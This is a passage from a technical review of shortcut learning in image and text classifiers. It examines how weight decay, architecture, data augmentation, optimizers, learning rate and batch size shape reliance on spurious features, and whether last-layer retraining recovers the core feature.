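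The ReLU networks, trained on both datasets for 1,000 passes, behaved more like the tanh random-features model than like linear regression, and relied substantially on the shortcut when weight decay was negligible. The direction of this result matches the theory, but the theorem does not cover these networks, and stopping training after a fixed number of passes can itself act like a ridge penalty.

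### Whether linear models are biased

Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no availability bias, whereas Bombari and Mondelli show that a linear model with a ridge penalty relies on the shortcut. To compare the two results, multiply the shortcut in the two-variable example by an amplification a. Reliance becomes

$$C = \frac{a^2\alpha^2\tau}{(1+\tau)(a^2+\tau)-a^2\alpha^2}$$

| Data and penalty | Reliance at a = 1 | Reliance at a = 10 |
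|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9, no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.9, τ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| α = 1, penalty shrinking to zero | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With imperfectly correlated features and no weight penalty, a linear model fully compensates for the amplification by adjusting its weights. Hermann and colleagues saw something close to this in their linear networks, which they trained without any stated weight decay on many more examples than coordinates. A weight penalty makes amplification matter, because an amplified feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output.

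The last row matches the tightly packed classes in Hermann and colleagues' theorem, which make the two features perfectly correlated. Bombari and Mondelli rule this case out by requiring the shortcut to vary somewhat independently of the core feature. In the last row, the linear model relies almost entirely on the amplified shortcut, but the theorem's sensitivity measure doesn't capture this reliance.

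The two results are therefore compatible. A linear model's actual reliance on features is free of availability bias only if the data separate the two features and training continues long enough without a penalty. So Hermann and colleagues' linear networks should become biased towards amplified features if they are trained with weight decay or stopped early. Neither paper reports this experiment.

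## Architecture, data augmentation and optimizer

Two networks of the same size can learn different features from the same photographs if they differ in activation function, data augmentation or optimizer. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from experiments. Theorems exist only for the effects of optimizer and batch size, and only in very simplified models.

### Complexity before training

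Valle Pérez and colleagues showed that random weights usually produce simple functions in a small network with binary inputs. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the parts of a network that cause this. They drew weights at random, evaluated each untrained network on a grid of two-dimensional inputs, and broke the resulting pattern into waves. If the wave of frequency k has size a_k, the pattern's complexity is its average frequency:

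$$\text{complexity} = \frac{\sum_k k\,a_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

A gentle slope scores low on this measure and television static scores high. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on Lempel-Ziv compression, correlated closely with it.

| Lowers complexity | Little effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations |
| Small weights | Size of the bias terms | Large weights |
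| Layer normalization | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying activations together, as attention does |

The activation function determines how larger weights affect a network's output. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 20 multiplies its output by 20 and leaves the shape unchanged. But sin(x) rises steadily between −1 and 1, while sin(20x) crosses zero 13 times in the same interval. Large weights therefore make a sine network's output oscillate. ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size tested. Layer normalization rescales activations to a fixed spread, which cancels the effect of weight size. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the nonlinear steps.

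If trained networks inherit this preference, a network whose random functions are simple should favour a simple shortcut, and one whose random functions are more complex should learn the core feature more easily. Teney and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits placed next to a coloured band. The target was a number proportional to both the digit and the colour's intensity, so either feature was enough to predict it. They trained two-layer networks and varied a multiplier α placed just before the activation function. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, the networks relied on colour when α was small. As α increased, accuracy on the digit rose to a peak and then fell.

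The result fits the prediction, but a larger effective learning rate could also explain it. Under plain gradient descent, a multiplier of α is equivalent to starting with weights α times larger and using a learning rate α² times larger. Large learning rates can reduce shortcut reliance by themselves.

Complexity also can't explain every effect of architecture. Hermann and colleagues found in 2023 that deeper ReLU networks were more biased towards an amplified shortcut. Yet depth hardly changes the complexity of an untrained ReLU network, and the two features in their study were equally complex and differed only in scale.

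Removing the preference for simplicity altogether doesn't help either. Teney and colleagues built a network that, with random weights, computes functions containing all frequencies equally, but it generalized so badly that it was practically useless. The choice of activation function also affects language models. An untrained GPT-2 produced more compressible text with ReLU than with its usual activation, and less compressible text with tanh or sine. That experiment measured only complexity and did not test whether the models learn shortcuts.

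### Texture and shape

The best-known test of architecture uses pictures in which texture and shape conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) gave the shape of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was about 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50.

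A convolutional layer combines pixels from a small neighbourhood, which suits texture. A *vision transformer* divides the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer, so one might expect it to use shape more. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a transformer with 22 billion parameters. But that network had trained on billions of images and the ResNet-50 on about 1.3 million, so the gap between 87% and the ResNet-50's 22% reflects data and size as well as architecture.

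Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) separated several of these factors in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained convolutional networks directly on pictures with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, so convolution doesn't prevent a network from learning shape. The authors then compared networks trained on ImageNet, varying one factor at a time:

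- **Architecture and training objective.** Both had small and largely independent effects. The objectives included ones that don't use labels. Every combination still gave mostly texture answers.
- **Cropping.** Standard training shows the network a random rectangle from each photograph, which can be as small as 8% of its area. Less aggressive cropping increased shape bias.
- **Colour distortion, blur and noise.** These also increased shape bias. Combined with gentler cropping, they produced networks that chose shape more often than texture.

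Augmentation had a much larger effect than architecture or objective. The 2020 comparison predates most work on vision transformers, so it doesn't show how much of the later gain came from attention.

### How augmentation changes the two features

Augmentation can make a feature less reliable. Suppose a dataset has an agreement rate of q = 0.95 and the shortcut is the picture's colour. During training, the programmer replaces the colour with a random one in a fraction r of the pictures. Half of the replacements agree with the label by chance, so the new agreement rate is

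$$q' = (1-r)\,q + \frac{r}{2}$$

At r = 0.5 this is 0.725. The factor 4q(1 − q), which measures how strong the core feature's gradient remains after a network has learned the shortcut, rises from 0.19 to 0.80. The core feature then gets about four times as much training signal. (This assumes that the network can't tell which pictures have been recoloured.)

Blurring mainly makes fine patterns such as fur less available, because it weakens them more than it weakens outlines. Cropping can instead make the core feature less predictive. A crop from the middle of a cat contains plenty of fur but no outline, so shape no longer fully predicts the label in training, although it did in the original photographs. Relying on texture is therefore partly correct for the data the network sees.

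An augmentation helps only if it disturbs the shortcut more than the core feature. Recolouring does little to hide the lakes in Waterbirds, because a network can still recognize them from their ripples. Recolouring would also harm a classifier that needs colour to tell lemons from limes.

### Why rescaling each weight can help

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step the two averages contain a single gradient g, so the update is g/|g| and every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

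To see the effect, take Nagarajan and colleagues' dataset with two numbers per example, a core feature of ±1 and a shortcut of ±B. A linear classifier starts from zero weights, so every example has a pull of ½. The average gradients push the two weights up by

$$g_c = \tfrac12, \qquad g_s = \tfrac12 B(2q-1)$$

The output depends on each weight multiplied by its feature, so under gradient descent the shortcut's scale B enters twice, once through the weight and once through the feature. After one step, the shortcut contributes B²(2q − 1) times as much to the output as the core feature does. Under Adam, both weights are equal after one step, so the ratio is B.

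| Shortcut scale B | Agreement rate q | Shortcut ÷ core, gradient descent | Shortcut ÷ core, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Adam reduces the early advantage of a shortcut feature with large numerical values, but it also discards the information that the shortcut is unreliable. In the last row, a weakly correlated shortcut gets the same first step as a perfectly correlated one. Smaller batches restore some of this information, because the shortcut's gradient then changes sign from batch to batch and partly cancels in the running average.

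The advantage also depends on each feature having its own weight. If the data are rotated by 45 degrees, both input coordinates mix the two features. With B = 10 and q = 0.95, the shortcut then dominates both gradients and gives them the same sign. Adam's first step therefore moves both weights equally, which puts it entirely on the shortcut. Gradient descent is unaffected by the rotation. Pixels rarely correspond to single features, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to photographs.

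### What the theorems on Adam cover

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. The data lie in a plane, with one negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the most accurate boundary uses both coordinates and bends around the negative cluster.

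The output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, the data are unlimited, and the loss is −y·f(x), which never emphasizes some examples over others. If the clusters are far enough apart, gradient descent with very small steps turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis, and the boundary becomes a straight vertical line. The second theorem covers training that replaces each gradient with its sign, which is Adam without its running averages. Neurons with positive output weights then settle on the two diagonals, and the boundary bends. This result also needs small starting weights and a separation between the clusters that is neither too small nor too large. Another theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight one.

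The proof for Adam with long running averages covers only clusters shrunk to single points. At the cluster positions of the main example, 35% of neurons end up pointing exactly along the positive horizontal axis under gradient descent and 20% under Adam.

Both coordinates in these theorems remain valid at test time, so neither is a shortcut. The theorems therefore show that sign updates can lead a network to use a second feature it would otherwise ignore, but not that the network will prefer a core feature over a misleading one. Gradient starvation also cannot occur under the constant pull, so Adam's advantage here comes from a different mechanism.

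Late in training, Adam may even make memorization easier. Vasudeva and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in linear logistic regression on separable data, Adam ends at the classifier that minimizes its largest weight, whereas gradient descent minimizes the sum of squared weights. A classifier can spread small weights over thousands of noise coordinates without increasing its largest weight, which should make it easier for Adam to memorize counterexamples.

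### Adam against SGD in experiments

The same paper compares the two optimizers on several datasets. The first row of the table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on the digits-and-vehicles task, where the digit is a shortcut at q = 0.95. The other rows use pretrained networks. All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, with the variation between runs.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
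|---|---|---|
| Digits above vehicles | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments (text) | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the variation between runs, so they aren't evidence of a difference. On CivilComments, SGD also had much lower average accuracy (73.0% against 83.7%), which suggests that it trained the network poorly overall. The MultiNLI result is more convincing, because average accuracy differed by less than two points while worst-group accuracy differed by 13. For digits above vehicles, Adam's advantage disappeared when q rose to 0.99, where both optimizers scored below 1%.

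Tuning is a problem in most of these comparisons. For the text datasets, the researchers tried one learning rate for SGD and two for Adam. They did search over learning rates for both optimizers on the staircase data of Qiu and colleagues, with an 8-bit core feature, a one-bit shortcut and q = 0.9. SGD reached 89.6% accuracy on new data from the training distribution, about what the shortcut alone would give, and Adam reached 97.9%. Adam's lead was much smaller with three other ways of setting the starting weights, where SGD reached 95% to 96% and Adam 97% to 98%.

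### Large learning rates

The learning rate can matter as much as the optimizer. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network with SGD at various constant learning rates, usually until they fitted every training example. Their test sets broke the link between shortcut and label. On coloured digits with q = 0.975, a ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% depending on the learning rate, and generally rose with it until training became unstable. A ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 86.4%, and a small fully connected network's only from 72.7% to 76.1%. On CelebA, a pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

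Barsbey and colleagues explain this by the size of the network's outputs. Early in training the network follows the shortcut, and a large learning rate makes its weights and outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong predictions on minority examples. They prove that if a network predicts from the shortcut and all its outputs are multiplied by k, the ratio of minority loss to majority loss grows like k·e^(αk), where α is the majority margin before scaling.

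The loss ratio doesn't show which feature benefits, so it helps to calculate the pulls. Start from the best background-only score in Waterbirds, at q = 0.95, and multiply it by k:

| k | Minority group's share of the loss | Net pull on the background score | Pull on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 99.1% | −0.047 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 99.97% | −0.050 | 0.050 |

Overconfidence almost halves the pull on the bird, because the majority images stop contributing and a minority image's pull can't exceed 1 however wrong the prediction. The core feature benefits instead from the change in the pull on the background, which goes from zero to strongly negative. With a large learning rate, this produces a large step away from the shortcut. After that step the margins are small again, so every image has a substantial pull and the network has another chance to learn the bird.

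According to a second proposition in the paper, the part of the network that computes the shortcut receives far larger gradients than the part that computes the core feature. The proposition assumes that the core part has already settled and no longer receives gradient from minority examples, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Qiu and colleagues assume the opposite, that the shortcut part has settled while the core part is still learning.

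The experiments give better support. In ResNet-18 networks, accuracy on the unlinked test data correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. On coloured digits, at a learning rate of 0.1, almost all the neurons that responded mainly to the digit early in training continued to do so, while many colour neurons switched. On CIFAR-10, reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 over the first 1,000 steps kept nearly all of the benefit, so the effect happens early.

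This account conflicts with a suggestion by Puli and colleagues that large learning rates might help by keeping the margins of majority and minority examples similar. Barsbey and colleagues compared the two groups' final losses, averaged over the training set, on two datasets, and on both the losses were closer at low learning rates. On two-digit pictures, the majority loss was about 1/100 of the minority loss at a low rate and less than 1/100,000 of it at a high rate.

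There is also some evidence that the learning rate affects whether networks rely on texture. On ordinary CIFAR photographs, maps of influential pixels showed that networks trained at low rates used backgrounds and surface patterns, while those trained at high rates used outlines. The researchers chose the displayed pictures from those that high-rate networks classified correctly and low-rate networks mostly did not, which exaggerates the contrast. But two automatic measures, including the share of influence falling on the background, showed a difference in the same direction.

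Varying several other settings gave similar ranges of accuracy in a ResNet-18. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy as each setting varied. The two-digit pictures have a dim core digit beside a bright shortcut digit, and the last column shows accuracy on a ten-class version of digits with photographs.

| Setting varied | Coloured digits | Two digits | Digits with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
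| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 88.1–96.4 | 24.3–47.5 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 85.4–96.6 | 26.0–46.2 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 85.6–95.7 | 25.9–46.4 |
| Sharpness-aware step size | 68.7–91.0 | 85.7–95.8 | 26.3–34.1 |

The argument for preferring large learning rates is that they also make networks easier to compress. Adjusting batch size or momentum gives about the same accuracy. Momentum isn't really a separate remedy, though, because it also lengthens the steps. It adds past updates to the current one, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.99 makes the steps about 90 times longer when the gradients keep pointing the same way.

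### Sharpness-aware minimization

In the last row of that table, the variable is an adaptive form of *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM). At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights, and applies that gradient. Its designers wanted solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) proposes that SAM also suppresses features the network has already learned well, which helps it learn others.

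A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a linear classifier has learned the best background-only score at q = 0.95 and gives the bird no weight. The background's gradient is zero, so SAM's trial step changes only the bird's weight, in the wrong direction. With ρ = 1, this lowers every margin by 1. The majority margin falls from 2.94 to 1.94, which more than doubles each majority image's pull. The total pull rises from 0.095 to 0.168 on the bird and from 0 to 0.07 on the background. So SAM strengthens learning of both features, and the core feature gains only somewhat more.

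Barsbey and colleagues found that tuning sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) worked as well as tuning the learning rate on the tasks with coloured digits and with two digits. On the harder task with photographs, SAM reached at most 34.1% accuracy, while tuning the learning rate reached 47.5%. SAM's benefit may depend on how hard the core feature is to learn, but three small datasets can't establish that.

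### Variance and the early preference for shortcuts

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) studies how batch size affects what happens after a network has learned a shortcut. It begins with an account of why the shortcut comes first. For a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed neural tangent kernel, approximated by a quadratic, it proves that the directions the network learns fastest lie close to the directions in which the inputs vary most. For N inputs of length 1, the sine of the largest angle between the two sets of directions is at most

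$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{1+(N-1)\rho^2}{\delta}$$

where ρ here is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between two different training examples, and δ is the gap between the last variance included and the next one.

This bound is weak for real images. If two training images are nearly identical, ρ is close to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the gap exceeds about 48% of the total variance. In the paper's test on red and green digits with q = 0.9, colour explains only 25.4% of the variance.

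The test still supports the general idea, and more strongly than the paper claims. The paper reports that the digit's class explains 16.6% of the variance. But class and colour agree 90% of the time, so the average picture of each class also differs in colour. If shape made no difference to the average picture, class would still explain 0.8² × 25.4%, or 16.3%, of the variance. Almost none of the variance attributed to the digit is therefore due to its shape.

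Another theorem shows that noise obscures weak features more than strong ones. If a feature's direction has strength β and the random noise has strength σ, the direction estimated from the data has a squared overlap of 1 − σ²/β² with the true one, and no overlap once σ reaches β. If the shortcut has strength 3 and the core feature 1.5, raising the noise from 1 to 1.4 lowers the shortcut's squared overlap from 0.89 to 0.78 and the core feature's from 0.56 to 0.13. In the experiments, adding noise to coloured digits likewise increased reliance on colour.

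Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that noise helped networks use shape, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because the shortcuts differ. Pixel noise hides a fine texture more than an outline, but it hides a thin pen stroke more than a uniform colour.

### Full batches, small batches and the game

The paper then treats training as a game in which each training example is a player that pushes the weights towards either the core feature or the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss. The share of examples using the strategy with the higher average payoff grows, and each example also switches strategy at random with a small probability ε.

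The payoffs depend on how far training has already developed each feature (w_c for the core feature, w_s for the shortcut) and on a number γ between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the two interfere. In an invented case with γ = 0.5, w_c = 0.1 and w_s = 0.2, the paper's formulas give:

| Strategy of the example | Payoff when the update trains the core feature | Payoff when it trains the shortcut |
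|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Shortcut | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The best outcome is for every example to follow the core strategy. But with the full dataset in each update, that strategy pays more only if at least two thirds of the examples already follow it. Random switches are therefore more likely to carry the population from core to shortcut than back. The paper proves that as time goes to infinity and ε then goes to zero, all examples end up following the shortcut. This holds as long as training has not already developed the shortcut too far ahead of the core feature. (The theorem as printed limits the core feature's lead instead, but the proof uses the shortcut's.)

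With small random batches, the theorem gives the opposite result. If payoffs are higher when all examples follow the core strategy than when all follow the shortcut, and the dataset is large enough, every example ends up following the core strategy. This is apparently because a few examples that switch to it by chance can land in the same batch, where they reinforce one another and get higher payoffs than the shortcut followers. The table's values satisfy the conditions of both theorems, so the model predicts opposite outcomes from the same state depending only on batch size.

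These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. Separate groups of neurons must already exist for each feature, and the two strategies must push in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts. More importantly, the model assumes that training the shortcut hurts core examples, while training the core feature helps shortcut examples. This asymmetry gives the shortcut its advantage under full batches, even before the network has learned anything. The limits are also far from practice, since the lucky batches may take much longer to appear than any real training run lasts. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that SGD learns a shortcut first is compatible with this result because it covers the start of training.

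A final theorem models the strength of the two features with a stochastic differential equation. Under further conditions, more noise in the updates never increases the shortcut's final lead, and once noise in the data is above some level, adding more never reduces that lead.

The direct experimental test is small. It trained a fully connected network on the coloured digits, using either full batches or batches of 128. The network fitted all the training data both ways, but its gradients grouped the examples by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training. Accuracy on new data was 97.1% for full batches and 98.1% for small ones, but the new data had the same colour correlation as the training data. If every mistake fell in the minority group, that group's accuracy would be 71% and 81%, so the difference could be substantial. The paper doesn't report accuracy by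 group, but it does find that a direct measure of shortcut bias falls as batches get smaller.

Barsbey and colleagues' measurements show that batch size can matter a great deal. Small batches may help SGD but weaken Adam's advantage. In the three-cluster data, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam learned a straighter boundary with batches of 50 than with the full dataset, so batch noise reduced the use of the second feature. This may be because noisy gradients bring Adam's average update closer to that of ordinary gradient descent. However, neither theory covers both optimizers, and a fair test would have to tune the learning rate separately for each combination of optimizer and batch size.

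## Whether the core feature is learned but not used

Suppose a network labels every waterbird in a forest as a landbird. It may never have learned to represent the bird, or it may represent the bird but give it too little weight compared with the background. Both cases produce the same predictions, but researchers can tell them apart by retraining the network's last layer.

The earlier layers of an image network turn each picture into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. In last-layer retraining, researchers freeze the earlier layers and fit new last-layer weights on data with balanced groups. If a weighted sum of the embedding can identify the bird, worst-group accuracy should rise sharply. If the embedding contains information only about the background, no choice of weights can raise worst-group accuracy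 above 50%.

A small model shows how a network can know the bird and still ignore it. Let the score be the sum of a background part of size γ_s and a bird part of size γ_c, so that the margin is γ_c + γ_s on the majority group and γ_c − γ_s on the minority group. For a given γ_c, the logistic loss is lowest when the two groups' pulls on the background part cancel:

$$\frac{q}{1+e^{\gamma_c+\gamma_s}} = \frac{1-q}{1+e^{\gamma_c-\gamma_s}}$$

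At q = 0.95, this gives:

| Bird part γ_c | Best background part γ_s | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 8.53 |

The networks in the first two rows misclassify every minority image. Retraining on balanced data changes q to ½, which makes the best background part zero. This corrects every mistake in the second row but can't help in the first, where the network has learned nothing about the bird. The minority margin turns positive once γ_c passes about 1.8.

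### Retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed this procedure in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and called it Deep Feature Reweighting. They first checked whether networks trained on Waterbirds could recognize the birds at all. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of the dataset in which the bird type and background agreed at different rates, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background.

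| Agreement rate in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognized birds about equally well in all three cases when the background was removed. The score for a Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background, as assumed in the small model.

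Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then used last-layer retraining to compare training methods. They fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings of validation images, with equal numbers from each group, and averaged the weights over ten different balanced samples. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a network with ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%. A network trained with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group, went from 90.6% to 90.0%. On every dataset they tested, specialized training methods improved on ordinary training by at most one or two points once both networks had new last layers. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from weighting the features better.

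With a stronger pretrained network called ConvNext, ordinary training followed by retraining reached 97% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 92% on the worst CelebA group. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 46% to 82% in a ResNet-18 and from 66% to 86% in a vision transformer.

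All these networks started from pretrained weights. *Complexity Matters* (2024) points out that the core feature is often easy to decode from a pretrained network before any training on the task, and that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the core feature, the bird. The Waterbirds results are therefore better evidence that biased training preserves a core feature than that it creates one.

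In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 without pretraining on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut. The bottom half contained the core feature, which was another digit, an item of clothing, or a vehicle (a car or truck), depending on the task. At q = 1, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three tasks. A classifier fitted to the network's embeddings could still identify the bottom digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicle. At q = 0.99 and 0.95, it could identify all three almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

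(They used a fitted classifier because blanking out the top half is an unreliable test. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty space as a 1.)

The vehicle result agrees with experiments on digits above photographs by Shah and colleagues and by Tsoy and Konstantinov, which also used q = 1. A few counterexamples seem to be enough for the network to represent a difficult core feature, even if it then gives that feature too little weight.

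### When retraining falls short

*Complexity Matters* also tests two tasks in which the shortcut is nearly as hard to learn as the core feature. One uses a 14-bit core staircase and a 10-bit shortcut staircase, with q = 0.9 and 60,000 examples. The other pairs photographs, with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the shortcut, at q = 0.95. Converting the reported correlations into accuracy on balanced data gives:

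| Task | Trained without the correlation | Ordinary training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Hard photographs | 85% | 69% | 78% |

Retraining recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy on the staircase task and a little over half on the photographs. The rest of the loss must come from the representation, or from information in it that a linear layer can't extract. So the same network can both represent the core feature poorly and fail to use some of what it has learned about it.

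Noise in the core feature is another possible cause. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a model in which both features are noisy and finds that retraining is guaranteed to work well after ordinary training only when the core feature is less noisy than the shortcut. When the shortcut is less noisy, training does less to develop the core feature.

Whether a model learns the core feature also depends on the training objective. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) studies the classification of graphs, which are sets of linked nodes. Fitting a new two-layer classifier to frozen embeddings worked well when the embeddings came from ordinary training on labels. It worked much less well when they came from infomax, which trains without labels and makes embeddings preserve information about their inputs. The infomax embeddings contained mostly shortcut information.

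### Separate neurons for each feature

If the core feature and the shortcut occupy different neurons, retraining is easy because it only has to reduce the influence of the shortcut neurons. Qiu and colleagues found this separation in two-layer networks trained on parities and staircases. The neurons that learned the shortcut early kept their large weights on the shortcut bits. Other neurons, whose weights on those bits had not spiked early, later learned the core feature. In a four-layer network, core neurons in one layer took their input mostly from core neurons in the layer below.

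Their theory suggests why a shortcut neuron remains one. Suppose each of its weights on a shortcut bit is larger than all its weights on core bits combined. The core bits then can't switch the neuron on or off. A single bit of a parity doesn't help predict the answer, so the gradient on each core weight averages to zero. The neuron never learns the core feature, and a small network may run out of neurons that can.

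For images, they fitted one last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, then counted the neurons with large weights in each.

| Dataset | Core neurons | Shortcut neurons | In both | Expected in both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Digits above vehicles | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

Qiu and colleagues interpret the small overlap as evidence of two separate subnetworks. The last column, which is not in their paper, weakens that interpretation. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 neurons, so two random sets of 135 and 72 would share about 135 × 72 / 2,048 = 4.7. The observed overlaps are all slightly larger than expected by chance. The two layers use mostly different neurons, but the counts are not evidence that training keeps the features apart.

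### The shortcut remains after the core feature is learned

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, whether a network forgot the shortcut depended on the agreement rate. At q = 0.6, the shortcut became harder to decode as the network learned the core feature. At high agreement rates, the shortcut remained decodable and the weights on its neurons stayed large, even after long training with regularization. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* also shows in simulations that the shortcut can persist after the network learns the core feature.

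The small model at the start of this section explains this. As γ_c grows, the background part that minimizes the loss falls from log(q/(1 − q)) and levels off at half that value. At large margins the loss is proportional to q·e^(−γ_s) + (1 − q)·e^(γ_s), which is lowest at γ_s = ½ log(q/(1 − q)), not at zero as Qiu and colleagues state. This minimum is at 1.47 when q = 0.95, but only 0.20 when q = 0.6. So on biased data, minimizing the loss does not remove a strongly correlated shortcut, however well the network has learned the core feature.

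Retraining on balanced data removes that incentive. In the parity networks, the mean last-layer weight fell from 1.53 to 0.57 on core neurons and from 0.97 to 0.01 on shortcut neurons. In the staircase networks, it fell from 1.38 to 0.17 on core neurons and from 0.77 to 0.01 on shortcut neurons. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data also increased the weight on core neurons relative to shortcut neurons, but much less. The gains from retraining were largest early in training, when the core feature was still weak. The model also predicts this, because only a network with a small γ_c makes mistakes that changing the weights can correct.

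### A 2025 analysis that disagrees

Le and colleagues looked for shortcut neurons in pretrained image networks, with less clear-cut results. They used Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin photographs labelled benign or malignant. In their ISIC training set, 47% of the benign photographs contain a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so they inserted patches into malignant photographs to create the missing group for testing.

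A method called GradCAM maps the parts of a picture that most influence each neuron in the embedding. The neuron's *spurious score* is the share of that area that falls on the shortcut, averaged over 50 training pictures. In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, where the shortcut is a patch, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch and those below 0.2 to the skin lesion. Many neurons scored in between and responded to one or the other depending on the picture. In a vision transformer, the maps were more diffuse and showed no clear group of shortcut neurons.

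Turning off the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Last-layer retraining raised it to 71%, with 80% of the last-layer weights set to zero. If retraining worked by removing shortcut neurons, the average score of the remaining neurons should have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 0.40 to 0.39, and from 0.45 to 0.42 on Waterbirds. In the transformer it stayed the same or rose slightly. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining changes how neurons combine and leaves the shortcut in place. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) had earlier found that retraining discards many shortcut neurons, but that the retrained model still contains shortcut information.

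The two accounts can both be right, for different networks. Suppose neuron A responds to the bird plus the background, and neuron B to the background alone. A last layer that computes A − B recovers the bird perfectly. It gives B, the shortcut neuron, a large negative weight, so the average spurious score doesn't change, yet the output no longer depends on the background. When each neuron responds to only one feature, as in Qiu and colleagues' Boolean networks, the simplest solution is to set the shortcut neurons' weights to zero.

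The measurements also differ. Qiu and colleagues' figures for weights before and after retraining come from Boolean data designed so that the two features occupy separate input bits. The spurious score measures which part of the input a neuron responds to, which may not match the feature it encodes. The average score also appears to count every remaining neuron equally, regardless of its weight, so it can't rule out that retraining greatly reduced the influence of shortcut neurons without removing them.

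In contrast, pruning the whole network with PruSC, which removed 48% of the ResNet-18, raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC to 73% and cut the average spurious score to 0.18. A network can therefore reach about the same accuracy with or without most of its shortcut neurons.

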